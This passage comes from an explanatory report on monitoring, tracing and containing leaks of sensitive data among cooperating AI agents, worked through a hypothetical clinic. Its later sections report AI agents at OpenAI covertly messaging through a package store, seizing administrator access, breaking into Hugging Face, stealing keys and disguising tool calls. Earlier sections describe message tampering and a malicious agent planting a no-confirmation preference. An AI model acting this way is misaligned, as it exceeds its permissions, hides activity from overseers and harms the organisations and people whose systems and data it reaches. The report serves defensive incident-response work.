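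Changes outside the clinic's own agents can also affect detection. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a detector that measured how far a run's text lay from the text of successful runs. They scored it by the chance that it rated a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one, where 0.5 is guessing. The score fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when they replaced the model that played the customer but kept the same agent. The clinic should therefore repeat its test if, for example, the insurer replaces the chatbot that answers the intake agent.

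### What 100,000 runs would produce

Suppose 100,000 runs contain 100 real propagations, and NeuroTaint matches its benchmark results of 93.5% recall and an 8% false-positive rate.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real propagation | 94 | 6 | 100 |
| No propagation | 7,992 | 91,908 | 99,900 |

Only about 1.2% of the 8,086 alerts are real. On the benchmark, the same two rates gave a precision of 92.1%, because half of the scenarios contained a flow. With recall R, false-positive rate F and base rate p:

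precision = Rp / (Rp + F(1 − p))

| Share of runs with a real propagation | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|
| 50% | 92% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% |

A clinic whose agents over-share every day would start near the top of this table. Once it fixed the agents' instructions, most of its alerts would be false, even though the monitor was no worse than before.

For half the alerts to be real at a base rate of 0.1%, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09%. Shah and Kathrotia's test had no false alarms in 120 harmless runs, but that is too few runs to show a rate anywhere near that low. A monitor with a true false-positive rate of F has a (1 − F)¹²⁰ chance of raising no alarm in 120 independent harmless runs. At F = 2.5%, that chance is about 5%, the usual cut-off for ruling a value out. The highest plausible rate after n runs without a false alarm is approximately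 3/n, which also gives 2.5%. On 99,900 harmless runs, a 2.5% rate would mean about 2,500 false alarms, and with that system's recall of 98.3%, fewer than 4% of alerts would be real.

By the same approximation, the clinic would need about 3,000 harmless runs without an alarm to support a false-positive rate below 0.1%. At 200 runs a day, it can collect those in 15 days. In live use, the rate is easy to estimate because reviewers read the alerts anyway and nearly all the other runs are harmless.

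Recall is much harder to estimate from live runs. In this example, the monitor misses six or seven real cases among roughly 91,900 runs without an alert, so a reviewer who picked such runs at random would have to read about 14,000 to find a missed case. When leaks are this rare, planted cases are the only practical way to measure recall, so the clinic should keep planting a few every month.

### Adding a second reviewer

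Cai and colleagues tried four models as second reviewers of NeuroTaint's 203 alerts. The first two columns of figures are their results, and the last two apply the same rates to the 100,000 runs.

| Second reviewer | Real flows kept (of 187) | False alarms kept (of 16) | Real cases found | False alarms left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 187 | 16 | 94 | 7,992 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 126 | 0 | 63 | 0 |
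| GPT-4.1 | 169 | 1 | 85 | 500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 172 | 1 | 86 | 500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 179 | 0 | 90 | 0 |

If a reviewer keeps one false alarm in 16, about 15% of the remaining alerts are real, which is far better than 1.2%. The zeros in the last column are unreliable because 16 false alarms are too few to measure a rate. A reviewer that kept 17% of false alarms would still have about a 5% chance of dismissing all 16. If Opus 4.6 kept 17%, it would leave about 1,360 false alarms, and only 6% of the remaining alerts would be real.

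The reviewers also had an easier question than the clinic's. Their prompt instructed them to assume that data had moved, treat the benchmark's test markers as sensitive data, and decide only whether the action was unsafe. Unsafe actions included publishing, storing or executing the data. A reviewer with that prompt might judge a message that gives the scheduling agent a diagnosis to be safe, so the clinic would have to add its flow policy to the prompt and retest the reviewer.

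Some model reviewers are useless, and a simple accuracy score may not show it. In Naagarajan and Streif's test, where agents served simulated airline and shop customers, the model Mistral-24B judged 99% of runs to be failures. Its accuracy would have looked respectable because about 90% of the runs had failed, but its confidence scores separated failed runs from successful ones no better than chance.

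### Reviewer workload

At 200 runs a day, the clinic would take 500 days to reach 100,000 runs. With no second reviewer, it would get about 16 alerts a day, and a real one about every five days. If each alert takes ten minutes, someone would spend 2.7 hours a day on them, almost all of it on harmless runs.

People struggle to review alerts well for long. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout, and that analysts who face thousands of alerts a day routinely miss critical ones. They add that reviewing an agent's decision requires expertise in the subject. In the clinic, a security engineer may not know whether a scheduler needs information about a patient's epilepsy, while a nurse would know at once.

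Naagarajan and Streif conclude that when failures are rare, a monitor should rank runs for people to review. A reviewer with one hour a day could read the six alerts about the flows ranked highest in the clinic's policy. Grouping alerts by sender, recipient and field also helps. If one bad instruction has caused 300 alerts, the reviewer can read three of them and fix the instruction. The reviewer should also read a few low-ranked alerts chosen at random, because otherwise nobody would learn if the ranking was wrong.

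A second model requires extra computation, but the clinic can limit this by sending it only flagged runs. Srikumar and Nguyen describe how Anthropic did something similar with the classifiers that check its models' output. It ran a lightweight check on all traffic and a heavier analysis only on what the first check flagged, which cut the extra computation from 23% to about 1%.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

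If the clinic blocked every action that raised an alert at the rates above, it would stop about 85 harmless actions for each real leak. Blocking can prevent a leak, whereas a later review can only limit the damage, but blocking every alert is worthwhile only if one leak does more harm than 85 wrongful blocks. NeuroTaint can't block actions because it examines the log after the run.

The clinic could also hold an action until someone approves it. Shah and Kathrotia describe a system, AEGIS, that does this for high-risk tool calls. They also cite work in which holding external actions for checking reduced irreversible mistakes. The right choice depends on how much harm a delay would cause and whether anyone can undo the action.

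| Action that raised the alert | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance query with a diagnosis in it | Block | The clinic can't recall the data, and code can check the query against the flow policy |
| Weekly summary to managers | Hold for approval | An hour's delay does no harm |
| Urgent booking with a suspicious comment | Allow, and review the same day | A delay could harm the patient |
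| New note in shared memory | Store, but hide from other agents until someone reviews it | The note remains available as evidence |

### Tracing an alert in both directions

Suppose an alert on Thursday concerns a calendar comment for patient 4471 that reads "Has a seizure disorder". The investigator first saves copies of the logs, the memory store and the agents' instructions, and suspends automatic deletion. Otherwise the next memory consolidation could merge the relevant entries.

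The investigator then traces the diagnosis backward from the calendar entry to the intake agent's message, and from there to the patient database. This shows where the diagnosis came from but not why the intake agent sent it. The reason must be something else in the agent's context, such as a developer's instruction or hidden text in a referral letter. So the investigator has to keep tracing backward until they find something the clinic can fix.

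The forward trace should start from the diagnosis rather than from the calendar comment, because the comment may be only one of several copies. It might produce a list like this:

| Place reached | Evidence | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling agent's context | Delegation record | End the session |
| Calendar comment | Action record and the text itself | Remove the comment and keep a copy as evidence |
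| Scheduling agent's note in memory | Memory-write record | Hide the note from all agents |
| Draft of Friday's summary | Record that the reporting agent read the note | Hold the email |
| Software supplier's debugging log | Harness settings | Ask the supplier to delete the entry |

If the cause was an instruction, the investigator needs a second forward trace, from that instruction to every request the intake agent has written since the developer added it. That trace could find hundreds of other patients.

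The clinic should start containment before the list is complete. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March before anyone caught it. The clinic can pause the intake agent's messages and hold Friday's email as soon as the backward trace identifies the route. Cleaning up summaries that already draw on the note takes longer.

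### A hijacked team in Agent-BOM

Li and colleagues applied the same procedure to a staged attack on three agents, using Agent-BOM, their graph for OpenClaw. A planner assigned tasks to two executors, and the attacker altered the goal that the planner sent to one of them. The investigation had three phases:

1. The record of the message to the first executor indicated that its integrity check had failed. Tracing backward, the auditing software found that the planner's original goal contained different roles and tasks from those in the message. Someone had changed the message after the planner wrote it.
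2. The message had also failed authentication. Tracing forward, the software found that the executor had accepted it anyway, and that it had shaped the executor's goal, its decisions and its next message.
3. That next message went to the second executor, whose goal changed as well. The whole team was now working on something the user hadn't asked for.

The backward trace showed that neither the first executor nor the planner was at fault. An investigator who looked only at the second executor would have blamed the first, which had sent it the wrong instruction.

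In another case, a malicious agent told a second agent to send emails without asking the user to confirm. The second agent saved this as a user preference. When the user later asked for an email, the second agent sent one without confirmation. The backward trace led from the email to the stored preference and then to the malicious agent's message.

These cases show that the method can work when the evidence is available, but Li and colleagues report no error rates, so it is unclear how often it would succeed. In the hijacking case, the log already contained a field that marked the message as altered, which made the starting point easy to find. A message that discloses a diagnosis by mistake would pass every integrity check, so the clinic would need its flow policy to find the starting point. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the graph will be incomplete if a framework doesn't record messages,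 memory operations or how it assembled the context.

### Finding the cause in an ordinary log

Without lineage records, an investigator has to infer from the text which step went wrong. Who&When, a benchmark of 184 logs from failed multi-agent runs, tests whether a model can do this. Its annotators marked the decisive error in each log, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Shah and Kathrotia cite an early result in which the best of three methods identified this step in only 14.2% of cases.

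The best current result on all 184 logs appears to be 52.7%, from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The system first has a model work out which steps used content from earlier steps. It then marks suspicious steps, traces their sources and effects, and judges whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. In one log, DeFA correctly chose step 16, where an agent misread a table of film rankings. Another agent had retrieved the table at step 12, and step 19 gave the wrong count.

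Deng and colleagues also reran the three initial methods with a current model, GLM-5.2. All-at-Once gives the model the whole log, Step-by-Step checks each step in turn, and Binary Search repeatedly narrows the log by half.

| Method | Responsible agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-Once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Step-by-Step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Binary Search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
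| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

DeFA found the exact step almost three times as often as All-at-Once, but it was barely ahead in the last column. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, All-at-Once was slightly ahead within three steps, at 72.8% to 69.0%. An investigator willing to read a few steps on either side of the answer may therefore do about as well with the simplest method.

That probably won't work on long logs. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) used a small model, Qwen-7B, and reports that in the harder part of Who&When, many answers were more than 30 steps from the true one.

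Other recent systems are hard to rank against DeFA. *BLADE* (2026) reports identifying the exact step 57.6% of the time, averaged over five sets of logs. But All-at-Once scored 52.0% on those sets, so they must be much easier than the logs in the table. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) claims the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When, but Deng and colleagues didn't include its system in their comparison. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a finding more useful to an investigator, that first filtering the log for relevant steps improved all six methods tested.

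High scores on other benchmarks may also mean little. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests, a rule that always named the last step as the error was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of those agents had given up, and the labels put the error at the point where they stopped. When the researchers replayed 596 failures, only 66 (11.1%) had a step that demonstrably put success out of reach. A leak of copied data should be easier to locate, because the data has to cross a forbidden boundary and the first crossing is a definite event.

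### When only the final text survives

Sometimes there is no log at all, for example because someone pasted a report by several agents into an email and the company that ran them has deleted its records. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose a way to recover which agent wrote which part:

1. Each agent has a secret key. For every token it could write next, the key and the preceding tokens determine a number.
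2. As the agent writes, its software slightly favours tokens with high numbers.
3. An auditor who holds all the keys calculates each agent's average over a sliding window of w tokens.
4. The agent with the highest average probably wrote that passage. A lasting change in which agent leads marks a boundary between two authors.

If xⱼ(a) is the number that agent a's key gives to token j, the average for the window that starts at token t is:

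f(t, a) = (xₜ(a) + … + xₜ₊w₋₁(a)) / w

A passage by the intake agent might average 0.3 under its own key and close to 0 under the others.

With teams of four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. It also recovered the order in which agents followed one another, with a similarity of 0.91 to 0.95 out of 1. Favouring certain tokens had no significant effect on the agents' scores in arithmetic and school mathematics. Without keys, GPT-5-mini assigned at most about 32% of tokens correctly. A statistical method that compared each passage with a profile of each agent's text reached 73% to 77%, so an investigator with samples of the agents' earlier writing can still attribute much of the text without keys.

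Knowing which agent wrote each log entry helps only a little in finding the cause. When Nian and colleagues removed the agents' names from the Who&When logs, the three initial methods identified the responsible agent in at most 4.2% of cases. With names recovered from the keys, the methods identified it in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with 35.2% to 54.3% on the original logs. Their accuracy in identifying the exact step stayed below 15%.

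The method also requires every agent to have used its key when it wrote the text, and the auditor to hold the full list of keys. The software has to adjust the model's token probabilities, which may not be possible for a clinic that rents its model from a supplier. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and Nian and colleagues don't address attackers who remove or forge it.

It would help very little with Friday's summary, because the keys identify who wrote the words, not who supplied the information. The reporting agent wrote every sentence, so the keys would identify only that agent, even though the diagnosis came from the intake agent.

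### Recording what remains unknown

The investigator's report should state how the clinic knows each thing, and list the questions that nobody could answer.

| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Did the intake agent send the diagnosis to the scheduling agent? | Yes | The delegation record and the stored message |
| Did the "full context" instruction cause it? | Probably | The diagnosis appeared in all five replays with the instruction and in none of the five without it |
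| Did the diagnosis affect the choice of room? | Unknown | Nobody replayed the booking with a neutral diagnosis |
| Did a script copy the record elsewhere? | Unknown | The operating-system probe was off on Monday morning |
| Did anyone outside the clinic read the calendar comment? | Unknown | The calendar doesn't log who views an entry |

The last two rows need particular care because a forward trace that finds no further copies is informative only if the logs cover the channels copies could have travelled through. The clinic can't recover Monday's missing records, but it can switch the probe back on and add that channel to the next acceptance test.

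## When the effect appears later

The intake agent might save a note about patient 4471's epilepsy in June, and a manager might ask in August why a weekly summary mentioned it. This delay could have three causes. In delayed reuse, the note may have sat in memory for weeks before another agent read it. In gradual spread, agents may have read such notes slightly more often each week, so that no single day looked unusual. In late recognition, the log may have held clear evidence in June that nobody understood until August. The clinic has to know which of these happened, because better labels help with delayed reuse but not with late recognition caused by somebody closing an alert too early.

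### A forecast that waited three days

In Cai and colleagues' example of delayed reuse, an agent stores a forecast of $84.6 million for "Project Atlas" from a confidential document on day 1, and the figure appears in a report on day 4.

NeuroTaint reconnects the two sessions as follows:

1. When the agent stores the forecast, NeuroTaint saves a label in the entry's metadata that identifies the source document.
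2. At the end of the session, it saves its whole graph of tool calls and labels to disk.
3. On day 4, it reloads the graph. When the agent retrieves the note, the label comes back with it.
4. When the agent writes the report, NeuroTaint compares the text with the document from day 1, finds the figure, and reports the path from document to memory to report.

Cai and colleagues don't treat the retrieval in step 3 as a finding. This avoids an alert every time an agent reads an old note.

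The method works only if the label stays with the entry. If the clinic copies only the text of its notes to a new database, the diagnosis loses its history. A test that writes and reads a note within one session wouldn't reveal the problem, so the clinic should restart the whole system between the write and the read. The Atlas case is also fairly easy, because $84.6 million is a distinctive figure. A report that said only "margins look weak" would be much harder to match by comparing text.

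### Thirty-day logs and a 45-day wait

Suppose the clinic deletes its logs after 30 days and its memory notes after two months. The intake agent writes the note on 1 June. The reporting agent uses it on 16 July, 15 days after the clinic deleted the record of where the note came from. The clinic deletes the note on 1 August, and the manager asks about the summary on 20 August.

| What the clinic keeps | Evidence on 16 July | Evidence on 20 August |
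|---|---|---|
| All log records for 30 days | The note and the record of its use, but not its origin | None |
| Also, the note's source records for as long as the note exists | The whole chain | None |
| Source and use records until 90 days after the note's deletion | The whole chain | The whole chain |

The middle row follows the rule from Shah and Kathrotia mentioned earlier, that source text should last as long as any memory entry that depends on it. That solves the problem of the 45-day wait. It doesn't help on 20 August, because the effect of the note has outlived the note. The clinic therefore needs to add a margin:

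keep source records until = (latest deletion date of any entry that depends on the source) + D

D is the longest detection delay the clinic wants to be able to investigate, here 90 days. The records that have to last this long are mostly identifiers, hashes and labels. If the clinic deletes the text sooner, an investigator can still establish that the note drew on record 4471, but can't check what the record contained. Any margin also has to stay within the legal retention limits discussed earlier.

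Consolidation can keep data in memory past its original deletion date. If the memory software merges the June note into a new entry on 25 July, the new entry is kept for another two months, and another merge in September would extend that again. The source records would then have to be kept indefinitely. A better rule is for a merged entry to inherit the earliest deletion date among its inputs, just as it inherits the strictest confidentiality label. The clinic would lose some useful summaries early, but the software could rebuild them from notes that haven't expired.

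### How evidence decays before anyone deletes it

Rewording weakens the evidence even when every record survives. If the clinic consolidates its memory once a week, a note is rewritten six times in 45 days. If each rewrite had an independent 90% chance of leaving the diagnosis recognisable, the diagnosis would have a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of still being recognisable after all six.

A rewrite can also preserve a claim but lose the limits on its use. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this authority collapse. The researchers wrote pairs of conversation histories containing the same claim, such as "The user lives in Seattle". In one history the user says so directly, while in the other the claim comes from a tool or from the assistant and the user never confirms it. If a memory system stores the same sentence in both cases, an agent that later updates the user's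 profile can't tell whether the claim came from the user.

They tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions with seven models, using 350 pairs for each of the 49 combinations. In 48 of them, at least some unconfirmed claims became memories that implied more permission than their source gave. The other combination stored none of the 350 claims, so it could not make this error. On average, the error affected 17.8% of the unconfirmed claims. But the systems stored only 26.0% of those claims, so the error affected about two-thirds of the ones they stored (17.8/26.0).

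When Zhan and colleagues instructed the memory writer to keep the claim in question, 55.8% of the unconfirmed claims lost their limits. When they also told it to preserve who had made the claim and whether the user had endorsed it, the figure fell to 9.9%, with almost as many claims stored. In a separate test of a full pipeline, a model identified the message that supported each memory, and code turned that message's origin into a saved authority label. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to 0.0%. Success on permitted tasks hardly changed, at 39.7% without labels and 40.0% with them, but because the pipeline failed most of these tasks either way, this is weak evidence that labels don't reduce performance.

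In the clinic, a referral letter might claim that patient 4471 agreed to share records with the insurer, and the memory note might read "Patient agreed to share records". Six weeks later, neither the scheduling agent nor an investigator could tell from the note that the patient never said so.

Some evidence exists only on the model's server. The earlier figure of 25 out of 63 cases, in which leftover cache data changed a protected decision after a rollback, comes from *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026). The agent had to send a sensitive file to an approved recipient. It had previously explored an option that named an attacker as the recipient, and the application had dropped that option from the transcript. In 25 cases, the agent sent the file to the attacker even though the request it received no longer contained the attacker's name.

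The 63 cases cover seven open models, three ways of delivering the attacker's text and three strengths of wording. Two models failed in all nine of their cases, another failed in six, another failed in one and three never failed, so the overall rate of 25 in 63 is a poor guide to how often a clinic's own model would fail. The fault also occurs only if the server keeps a session's cache after the rollback. Caches that reuse only text present in the new request are unaffected. Rebuilding the cache from the remaining transcript prevented the fault in every case.

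Cached data is about the worst form of evidence for an investigator, because a server may clear the cache soon after the session ends. After 45 days, at most the cache identifier would remain, and only if the harness recorded it at the rollback.

### Spread too gradual to trigger an alarm

Suppose the reporting agent reads 20 notes labelled "diagnosis" on an average day, with a standard deviation of 4. A control chart with limits at three standard deviations raises an alert only above 32. If the average rises to 24, most days will still fall below that limit.

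The cumulative-sum test, also from factory quality control, adds up small excesses from day to day:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − K)

Here xₜ is the day's count, μ is the usual average and K is an allowance for ordinary variation. The test raises an alarm when the running total S exceeds a limit H. A common choice is half a standard deviation for K and five standard deviations for H, which gives 2 and 20 in this example. A day with 27 notes adds 5 to the total and a day with 19 subtracts 3, but the total never falls below zero.

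If the average rises by d notes a day, the total grows by about d − K a day, so:

time to alarm ≈ H / (d − K)

A shift of 4 notes takes about 20/(4 − 2) = 10 days to detect, while a shift of 12 notes takes about 20/(12 − 2) = 2 days.

| New daily average | Control chart, average time to alarm | Cumulative sum, approximate time to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 336 days | 140 days |
| 24 | 44 days | 10 days |
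| 32 | 2 days | 2 days |

These times assume that the daily counts are independent and normally distributed. The simple formula doesn't apply to the first row, because a rise smaller than K triggers an alarm only when random variation adds to it, so the 140 days come from a more exact approximation. Under the same assumptions, the test would give a false alarm about once in 930 days, or about once a month if the clinic ran it on 30 measurements.

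A real leak might grow steadily instead of jumping to a new level. If the average rose by 0.1 notes a day, it would take 20 days to exceed the allowance and roughly another 20 days for the total to reach 20. By then the agent would have read about 80 more notes than usual. The usual average has to stay fixed during this time, because an average updated with new data would also rise and hide the increase.

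The last day the total was zero gives a rough date for when the change began, which helps an investigator decide which runs to read first. For a steady rise like this one, that date would be about 20 days too late, so the search should begin well before it.

The choice of what to count matters at least as much as the choice of test. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind a model that later took part in a break-in, and measured how often the agents in that run communicated through unauthorised channels. The overall rate stayed fairly flat, but the more serious cases, such as sharing data that an agent wasn't meant to share, rose sharply. A cumulative sum of all unauthorised messages could have missed that rise, so the clinic should keep a separate total for messages that carry its most sensitive labels.

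### When people connect the evidence late

That break-in is the best-documented case of late recognition. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that it meant to keep isolated from the internet and from one another. The agents communicated anyway by leaving messages in a shared store of software packages. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

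The table lists separately when each event happened, when the people responsible found it, and when the public learned of it.

| Incident | Event | Discovery | Public disclosure | Spread between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' message board | From 12 May | About 26 May, by one internal team | 5 August | Yes |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July at Hugging Face, 20 July at OpenAI | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Yes |
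| Breaches in Anthropic's tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Not established |
| Data exposure at Meta | March | Two hours later | By 16 July | Not established |

The OpenAI dates come from the company's own technical report, except for 5 August, when, according to Fortune (2026), it first described the message board at a security conference. The date of an event can depend on how each party defines it. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face dates the attack from 9 July. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems from 11 July.

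OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem several times before they connected them:

- **About 26 May:** an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a test in which agents were using the package store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
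- **5 July:** after the store crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, but OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response weren't aware of the message board or its significance.
- **19 July:** another alert led to a new investigation. At first, nothing linked it to the break-in that Hugging Face had announced three days earlier.

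The evidence from OpenAI and Hugging Face was linked on 20 July, 55 days after the first sighting. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. The network name of OpenAI's package store also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. The two organisations could connect their evidence of the same event because their records contained the same identifiers. More alerts might not have helped, since the earlier ones had reached people who lacked the context to interpret them.

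The incident also involved delayed reuse. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found secret keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. The earlier agents had stolen a signing key on 13 July, so the material had probably been there for about six days. An investigator who looked only at the runs of 19 July would have missed where the keys and code came from.

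The most detailed account of the spread is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They reconstructed events from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

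Those records had serious gaps. The transcripts contained start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated those and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were missing some activity, partly because the agents' working environments had been reset. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR considers it unlikely that the agents altered the messages but can't rule it out.

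In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent also disguised tool calls, so the recorded command wasn't the one that ran. All the cases METR found were small experiments. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its automated graders and monitors receive. That is hard to reconcile with the disguised calls unless the two claims concern different records.

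METR's investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They estimated from this that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A clinic could run the same check on 100 randomly chosen memory notes. If it can't find the write record for ten of them, its forward traces will probably miss a similar share of flows.

Much less is known about the other cases. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says Anthropic and Meta both reported, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates Anthropic's breaches back to April and reports that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. The package spread between computers,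 which doesn't establish that agents passed data to one another.

Meta's two-hour exposure in March was separate from its testing incidents. Srikumar and Nguyen cover it in one sentence, which mentions one agent and doesn't describe the logs. Two hours is by far the shortest delay here, but the sentence isn't enough to judge how much data left the company during that time.

The incident involving Australia's Medicare portal took place on 18 June, and OpenAI knew of it in August, at least 44 days later. A 30-day log would have lost all its records from 18 June by 19 July, so 30 days can be too short even when no data stays in memory. The dates don't show whether any data passed between agents.

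### What late detection can still do

Once the clinic knows what to look for, it can search its old records for other affected runs, but the results depend heavily on the search term. OpenAI first selected about 285 transcripts for METR by looking for signs of known steps in the attack. A later search for the name of the message board's location found 1,196. The clinic should likewise search for every run that read the June note, rather than every run that contains the word "epilepsy".

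The clinic can also revoke the note, which means blocking every agent from retrieving it while keeping a copy as evidence. The forward trace described earlier shows which other entries drew on it. Suppose the memory software has merged the note with nine others. If the other nine notes still exist, the software can build a new summary from them without the diagnosis. If they don't, the clinic has to choose between losing all ten and leaving an entry that may still reflect the diagnosis. This is another reason to keep source records for as long as the memory built from them exists.

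Revoking memory entries doesn't have to make the agents worse at their work. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of facts that changed over time. In it, a memory that only added entries eventually did worse than no memory, while one that revoked contradicted entries stayed accurate. The study concerned outdated facts rather than leaks, but the mechanism is the same.

The clinic can notify people too, although how much this helps depends on the data. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, which made the agents' copies useless, but it couldn't take back the four private code repositories once the agents had downloaded them. The clinic has the same problem with Patient 4471's diagnosis. It can tell the patient what happened and ask whoever received the summary to delete it, but it can't verify that no copies remain.

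Deleting data doesn't necessarily undo its effect on a model either. When OpenAI took the compromised package store offline on 5 July, this also took down the first message board. OpenAI brought a rebuilt store online the next day, and by 8 July agents had set up a new board there. Their model had been in training while the first board existed, and OpenAI concludes that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of that model and its derivatives. The clinic's situation is simpler as long as its agents only read notes. If it trains a model on their transcripts, revoking a memory entry won't remove what the model has learned from that entry.

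### Controls that have to act before the flow

Monitoring alone is adequate only if the clinic can reverse the harm, or if:

time to detect + time to respond < time until the harm

On 11 July, the agents posted Hugging Face credentials on the message board 26 minutes after they first obtained data from one of the company's servers. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and pause the work automatically if nobody resolves it. An alert after 30 minutes would have come four minutes too late to stop that post. It could still have limited the damage, because the agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server about 11 hours after the post and took up to 13 more hours to gain administrator access across several groups of machines.

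The clinic can estimate how much harm a delay would allow. If 2% of its 200 daily runs leaked a diagnosis, a test that took ten days to raise an alarm would let through about 40 leaks. If the clinic can't accept 40, it needs a control that acts before the data moves, not a slightly more sensitive test.

Approval by a person or a fixed rule suits actions that nobody can undo, such as the insurance query discussed earlier. When an agent reuses data later, the approval has to happen at the time of reuse. A nurse who let the intake agent save a note in June didn't agree to have it appear in a managers' email in July.

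Isolation is better when agents don't need to exchange data, or when nobody can log the channel reliably. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same login for the package store, which let them leave messages there without breaking into anything. On 20 July it blocked their access and then removed the store from that environment. The clinic could give each agent its own memory store and let the reporting agent read only the number of visits. A diagnosis in the intake agent's notes would then have no direct route to the weekly summary, however long it stayed in the notes.

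When agents do need to share notes, an expiry date limits how late a note can be reused. If the June note had expired after 14 days, the reporting agent couldn't have read it on 16 July. The memory store should check the date each time an agent requests a note, because a nightly deletion job can fail without anyone noticing. Copies of the note, and any summary or file that draws on it, need the same expiry date. Agents can still read a note before it expires, so a diagnosis that the reporting agent should never see still needs to be isolated.
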